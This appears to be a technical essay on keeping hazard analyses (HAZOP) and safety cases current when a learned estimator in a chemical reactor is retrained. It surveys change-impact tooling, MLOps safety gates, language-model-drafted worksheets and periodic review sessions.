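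Limits on what the model can do give more protection, because they don't depend on knowing the cause. With the half-point limit, the learning version can swing at most one point more than the HAZOP version. Similarly, the temperature trip stops the feed at 110 °C whether or not anyone anticipated the cause. A plan that relies on such limits can cover unknown causes of hazards that the team already understands.

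Limits on updates don't protect against a loss of independence that nobody has identified. Suppose the laboratory analyser again begins to read one point low. A frozen estimator would not follow it, and the one-point gap between the display and the laboratory would be a warning. An estimator that learns from the laboratory would also move down, until the limit stopped it at half a point. The controller would then hold the true level at 4.5%, while the display showed 4% and the laboratory showed 3.5%. The estimator would still be within its permitted range, but the gap that serves as a warning would be only half a point.

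To catch this kind of problem, the plan has to cover where the training data come from as well as how the model performs. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying the training data, the training process and the finished model separately. In its example of a program that detects malicious software, the data passed and the other two failed. For the reactor, the certificate for the training process could last through several yearly updates, while each new dataset would need its own. This would help only if someone thought to ask which analyser had produced the results. The paper leaves open how to handle certificates as a model changes.

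Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and let an automatic policy approve updates in between. Under the law on FDA plans, the agency can require a manufacturer to give notice if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. The reactor's plan could include a similar condition, suspending automatic approval as soon as an incident has a cause that the worksheet doesn't list. Until the team met, the estimator would stay frozen, or return to the HAZOP version if the incident involved an update.

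## How much of the study has to be redone, and can that keep pace with updates?

A plant that retrains a model every month can't repeat the whole HAZOP each time. AIChE estimates that a typical analysis takes about a week, and the New South Wales guidelines recommend a team of five to eight people, so each study would take 200 to 320 person-hours, not counting preparation. Twelve studies a year would take up about a quarter of each specialist's working time, and weekly studies would take up all of it.

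Those figures are for a whole process unit. Redoing the rows for the reactor's estimator might take an afternoon, but the same specialists would still have to gather in one room every month. The plant can save time by redoing only the parts an update affects, or by giving part of the work to software.

### Tracing what a change affects

Change impact analysis means tracing which hazards, claims and evidence a change affects, so that the team can leave the rest alone. Developers have traditionally done this by hand, checking whether each piece of evidence in the safety case still supports its claim. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed that software should highlight some of the affected parts.

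Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, worked out a similar idea for learned components. Their example is a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a factory and uses a camera and a learned model to brake for obstacles. Another factory may have narrower corridors or faster traffic, so the safety case may not hold there. The method works like this:

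1. The engineers record the model in use, its safety case, and the document or test result behind each piece of evidence. They draw the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches.
2. They rewrite each piece of evidence or assumption, as far as possible, as a measurement or a logical formula that a program can check.
3. They attach tags to each one, such as "braking distance" or "false positive", and store everything in a database.
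4. An incident report, a new factory layout, a new regulation or an alarm from the vehicle's own monitoring starts the analysis.
5. Someone searches the database for the tags that the change touches. The software highlights the matching evidence and, where it can, recalculates the formulas.

One assumption in their safety case is that a false positive, where the model reports an object that isn't there, is only a nuisance. The vehicle stops for nothing, but whatever is behind it has room to stop too. In simplified form, the formula is:

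(gap behind ≥ braking distance of the follower) and (false positive) and (the combined sensors report an object close ahead) → the gap stays above zero until the vehicle has stopped

In a made-up example, a truck travels at 2 m/s and slows by 0.5 m/s every second. It needs 2² / (2 × 0.5) = 4 m to stop, so a rule that trucks must stay 5 m behind is enough. If the next factory lets trucks drive at 3 m/s, they need 9 m. A search for "rear-agent" or "braking distance" would find the assumption, and the software could calculate that 5 m is too short.

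The software has to check the following distance separately, though. An "if–then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a program that evaluated only the whole formula would report it as valid in the second factory, where the trucks follow too closely. Cheng and colleagues say they simplified the formula substantially, so a working version may already include this check.

The search can end in three ways:

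- **The evidence is still valid.** The engineers update the stored numbers and close the task. For example, if the camera system processes more images per second, the vehicle notices obstacles sooner and travels less far before it stops. Cheng and colleagues add that the engineers may still want to repeat some tests, in case the argument has gaps.
- **The evidence is repairable.** The engineers improve the system, perhaps by collecting more data, until every piece of evidence is valid again.
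- **The argument has to be rebuilt.** If a new model labels every pixel of the image instead of detecting whole objects, it can be wrong in different ways, and people probably have to rework the safety case.

Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that displays the tree, searches the tags and marks invalid evidence in red. It shows that the parts can work together. They report no measurements of how much time it saves, how often it misses affected evidence, or how well it works on a full-sized safety case.

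### The same method at the reactor

The reactor's worksheet would need some rewriting before software could search it. This is what a few entries might look like after the engineer retrained the estimator on last year's records:

| Evidence | Check | Tags | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreacted feed can't reach the limit between samples | 5 + 0.3 × 4.5 < 6.7 | feed valve, laboratory | Valid (6.35) |
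| The estimator is accurate at start-up | Average error ≤ 3% of range | estimator, start-up | Invalid (9%) |
| The laboratory can reveal a wrong estimate | No training sample dates from after the estimator entered service | estimator, laboratory, training data | Invalid |
| The trip is independent of the estimator | The trip's sensor is not an input | estimator, trip | Valid |

The engineer could repair the start-up evidence by adding the older records and retraining the model. The team would have to write a new argument for the laboratory check, based on reference samples.

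The third row is in the table only because someone realised that training data could weaken the laboratory check. If the team had tagged the row with "laboratory" alone, a search for "estimator" would have missed it. The method helps people find recorded connections faster, but it doesn't identify new ones.

Another way to limit the work is to organise the safety case so that few claims depend on the model. *The missing link* (2021) describes such a safety case for the part of an automated car that perceives its surroundings. The structure of the case depends on the task, so after retraining, engineers only have to recompute certain numerical bounds on fixed test datasets, and software can recalculate the claims that rest on them. This assumes that the list of claims and the test datasets still cover what can go wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is more cautious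 and treats extra checks for unintended behaviour as almost certainly necessary after a change to a learned component, while relying on ordinary procedures for conventional parts.

### Safety checks in the release process

Slow reassessment already limits how often railways update their software. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, report that updates are usually several months or years apart. They expect the obstacle-detection models in driverless trains to need updates throughout a train's life, because monitoring will reveal faults, surroundings will change, and new laws may require new tests.

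They therefore propose building the safety work into MLOps, the practice of automating how developers train, test, release and monitor models. A new version would go through these stages:

1. The developers test the model by itself.
2. They combine it with the train's other software and test the whole in simulation.
3. They repeat the tests on the train's own computer with physical sensors.
4. On the track, the new version first runs in shadow mode and then controls the train.
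5. Independent assessors review the safety case. Once the train is in service, monitoring collects data for the next version.

Each stage adds evidence to the safety case. Zeller and colleagues also link the hazard analysis to an engineering model of the train, so the two stay consistent as the design changes. But they consider it "hardly possible" to automate the analysis fully without safety experts. They leave open how software could adapt the safety case when operating conditions change, and how assessors could reuse earlier results for a changed system.

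Their project, called safe.trAIn, later tested how much of the evidence software could produce. The team started from a list of known problems with learned components, such as inaccurate labels. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) shows the method on a model that marks which pixels of a camera image are railway track. For each problem, the team sets goals specific to the train, turns them into measurable requirements, and chooses tests that could show the train meets them. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe the results for obstacle detection:

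| How far automation went | Examples |
|---|---|
| Software could produce much of the evidence | Robustness tests, training curves, checks on the data |
| Software calculated a result, but experts had to interpret it | Three-dimensional histograms that show how irregular the data are |
| People had to produce the evidence, with some help on documents | Reviews of data sources, performance requirements and design choices |
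| The project couldn't show that it had solved the problem | Differences between synthetic and real data; reliability in corner cases |

Corner cases are rare or extreme conditions, so the reactor's equivalent is start-up, where the bad retraining did the most damage. Setting the thresholds also often required expert judgement, because nobody could calculate how a given fault in the model would affect the safety of the whole train. The project created and assessed an example safety case, but this doesn't show that a safety case can be kept valid through several updates.

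*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) divides the work similarly. Software reruns the checks that take few resources after a change, and people review complex or high-impact claims. The analysis starts from parts of the argument that the designers marked in advance as needing later evidence or monitoring, so a team could easily overlook an unmarked part.

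*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of such mechanisms, covering fairness and privacy as well as safety. Some describe gates that block a new version until the required evidence exists. A gate could have stopped the engineer from installing the retrained estimator if the required evidence had included a start-up test. But many only propose designs or prototypes, and few show long-term use in production. The review lists automatic updating of safety arguments as a topic for future research.

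It also cites an analysis of 53,925 open-source software projects, in which developers adopted simple tools for recording experiments far more than tools for checking models after release. This is only indirect evidence about chemical plants, but a plant would probably buy or adapt the same tools.

### Software that drafts the worksheet

Software could also help with the HAZOP itself. *Automation for HAZOP study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024) reports that researchers have worked on this for more than 30 years, and identifies 75 articles from 2010 to 2023. Many of the older systems combine a digital version of the plant drawings with stored rules about causes and effects. They don't get tired and they treat similar cases consistently, but they handle unusual situations badly. Preparing the digital drawings can also make the study more expensive than an ordinary one.

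Stored rules would be little help with a retrained estimator. A rule that a stuck valve reduces flow applies in any plant, but the sensor faults that mislead the estimator can change with each version.

Language models can draft HAZOP worksheets without hand-written rules. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared worksheets from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini with one that experts had prepared. Each model received the same piping and instrumentation diagram and the same instructions. All four scored above 86% on F1, a measure of similarity that penalises both missing and extra content, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most, about 34 per worksheet, so at most about 13 of them would have been valid. The models also relied too much on procedures as safeguards instead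 of a variety of protective measures.

A worksheet can therefore look much like an expert's and still be mostly wrong. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, but the team would have to check every row and discard most of them. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones might do better.

Studies of other hazard analysis methods had similar results. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT with human experts on STPA, a method that looks for unsafe control actions, using an automatic braking system and an electricity management system as examples. ChatGPT was unreliable without human help, though they thought it might do better with careful design. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by ChatGPT and Gemini.

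Commercial tools have the same problem. *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, an article in The Chemical Engineer, describes a week's trial of HAZOP.AI. Better instructions greatly improved the results, but the tool still sometimes invented failures that weren't credible or drew conclusions that the information didn't support. The same account appears on the vendor's website, so it's unlikely to exaggerate the faults.

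For repeated studies, consistency matters as much as accuracy. Liang (2026) identifies reproducibility as a problem in a HAZOP workflow based on language models. If the software writes a different worksheet each time it examines the same estimator, the team can't tell which differences come from an update to the estimator. The supplier may also replace the language model between two studies. Nirujan and colleagues point out that models used as evaluators need version control and regular revalidation too.

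*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a partial solution for STPA. Ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. A HAZOP version could create eleven slots for the estimator's signal, one for each guide word in the table at the start. The slots would stay the same after an update, so a reviewer could compare the old and new drafts row by row. They would stop the language model from skipping LATE, but wouldn't ensure that its entry is correct.

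### Can automatic checks find an unknown hazard?

The main objection to all these methods is that they only recheck hazards already listed, whereas a HAZOP is meant to find hazards nobody has listed. An up-to-date safety case can therefore still omit the event that causes an accident.

Hazard lists have gaps even for systems without learned components. Gheraibia, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *Safety + AI*, cite studies of the process and construction industries that found significant gaps between the hazards people identified during analysis and those that emerged in operation. They propose software that learns a system's normal behaviour and looks for unusual readings. If the existing fault tree can't explain one, the software may recommend repairing the tree. They demonstrate this on a hypothetical aircraft fuel system.

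This could reveal a hazard that the team missed, but only after the plant had started to behave strangely. It could also miss an error that the instruments don't show, such as an estimate that is too low.

A better answer is to add a regular human session to the automatic tests described earlier. Less often than the model is updated, a team meets to discuss how the current version differs from the one studied in the last HAZOP. Like a Delta HAZOP, the discussion concentrates on what has changed, which leaves time to use the guide words properly.

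### A session on the differences

The plant might hold such a session for the reactor every six months, with six people for one day. That comes to 96 person-hours a year, compared with 2,880 if the same six people did a week-long study every month.

Before the meeting, an engineer runs the current estimator and the HAZOP version on every minute of the past year's readings, about 525,600, and lists the times when the two versions disagree by more than one percentage point. This comparison doesn't need laboratory results, so the shortage of start-up samples is less of a problem. The engineer also feeds both versions artificial readings, such as each sensor in turn reading 10% high, to cover conditions that the reactor hasn't met.

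The day could be organised like this:

| Time | What the team discusses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Changes since the last session | Six new versions, their training data, alarms and near misses |
| 2 hours | Where the two versions disagree | 1,200 minutes on cold winter nights, 400 during start-ups |
| 2 hours | Guide words for each group of disagreements | LESS: the new version reads 1.2 points lower on cold nights |
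| 1 hour | How people have adapted to the estimator | Operators raise the target to 4.5% in winter |
| 1 hour | Worksheet entries, actions and new tests | Add cold nights to the automatic tests |

The cold nights show why people are useful here. The disagreement lasts only 20 hours a year, so it hardly affects the average error. The old version read half a point high in winter, which is why the operators raised the target. The new version reads 0.7 points low on those nights, so when the display shows 4.5% the true level is 5.2%. The operators would then stop the feed when they saw the laboratory result, perhaps several times each winter.

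An automatic test of the estimator wouldn't reveal this, because it leaves out the operators' habit. The team would then stop the practice and record how often the laboratory check had been needed.

Six months is still a long time for a new hazard to go unnoticed. On the earlier figures, if an update as bad as the original retraining passed the tests the day after a session, it would add about a 1 in 2,200 chance of a runaway before the next session. That is a tenth of the risk added by waiting for a five-yearly revalidation, and limits on the estimator's output would reduce it further. The triggers described earlier can also bring the next session forward.

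The session would miss any hazard that both versions share, because their outputs would match. For example, if both had been trained on data from an analyser that read low, the comparison would not reveal the error. So the plant would still need an occasional complete HAZOP with a fresh team.

### The missing before-and-after study

Nobody seems to have published a HAZOP repeated on successive versions of the same model. The evidence on model updates comes from test scores, and the evidence on repeated HAZOPs comes from refineries with ordinary equipment. The HILLS paper applied its learned-component HAZOP to one underwater robot and did not repeat it after an update. So there is no measurement of how many worksheet rows a typical retraining changes, or how many of those changes a partial review would catch.

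A useful study would have one team examine the first version of a model and a second team examine an updated version without seeing the first team's worksheet. A third team would also need to examine the first version, because two teams can produce different worksheets for the same design. If the worksheets for the two versions differed no more than the two for the first version, the researchers couldn't attribute the differences to the update. A fourth team could start from the first team's worksheet and examine only what changed in the update. The researchers could then compare its results and hours with the second team's to see which new hazards it missed and how much time it saved.
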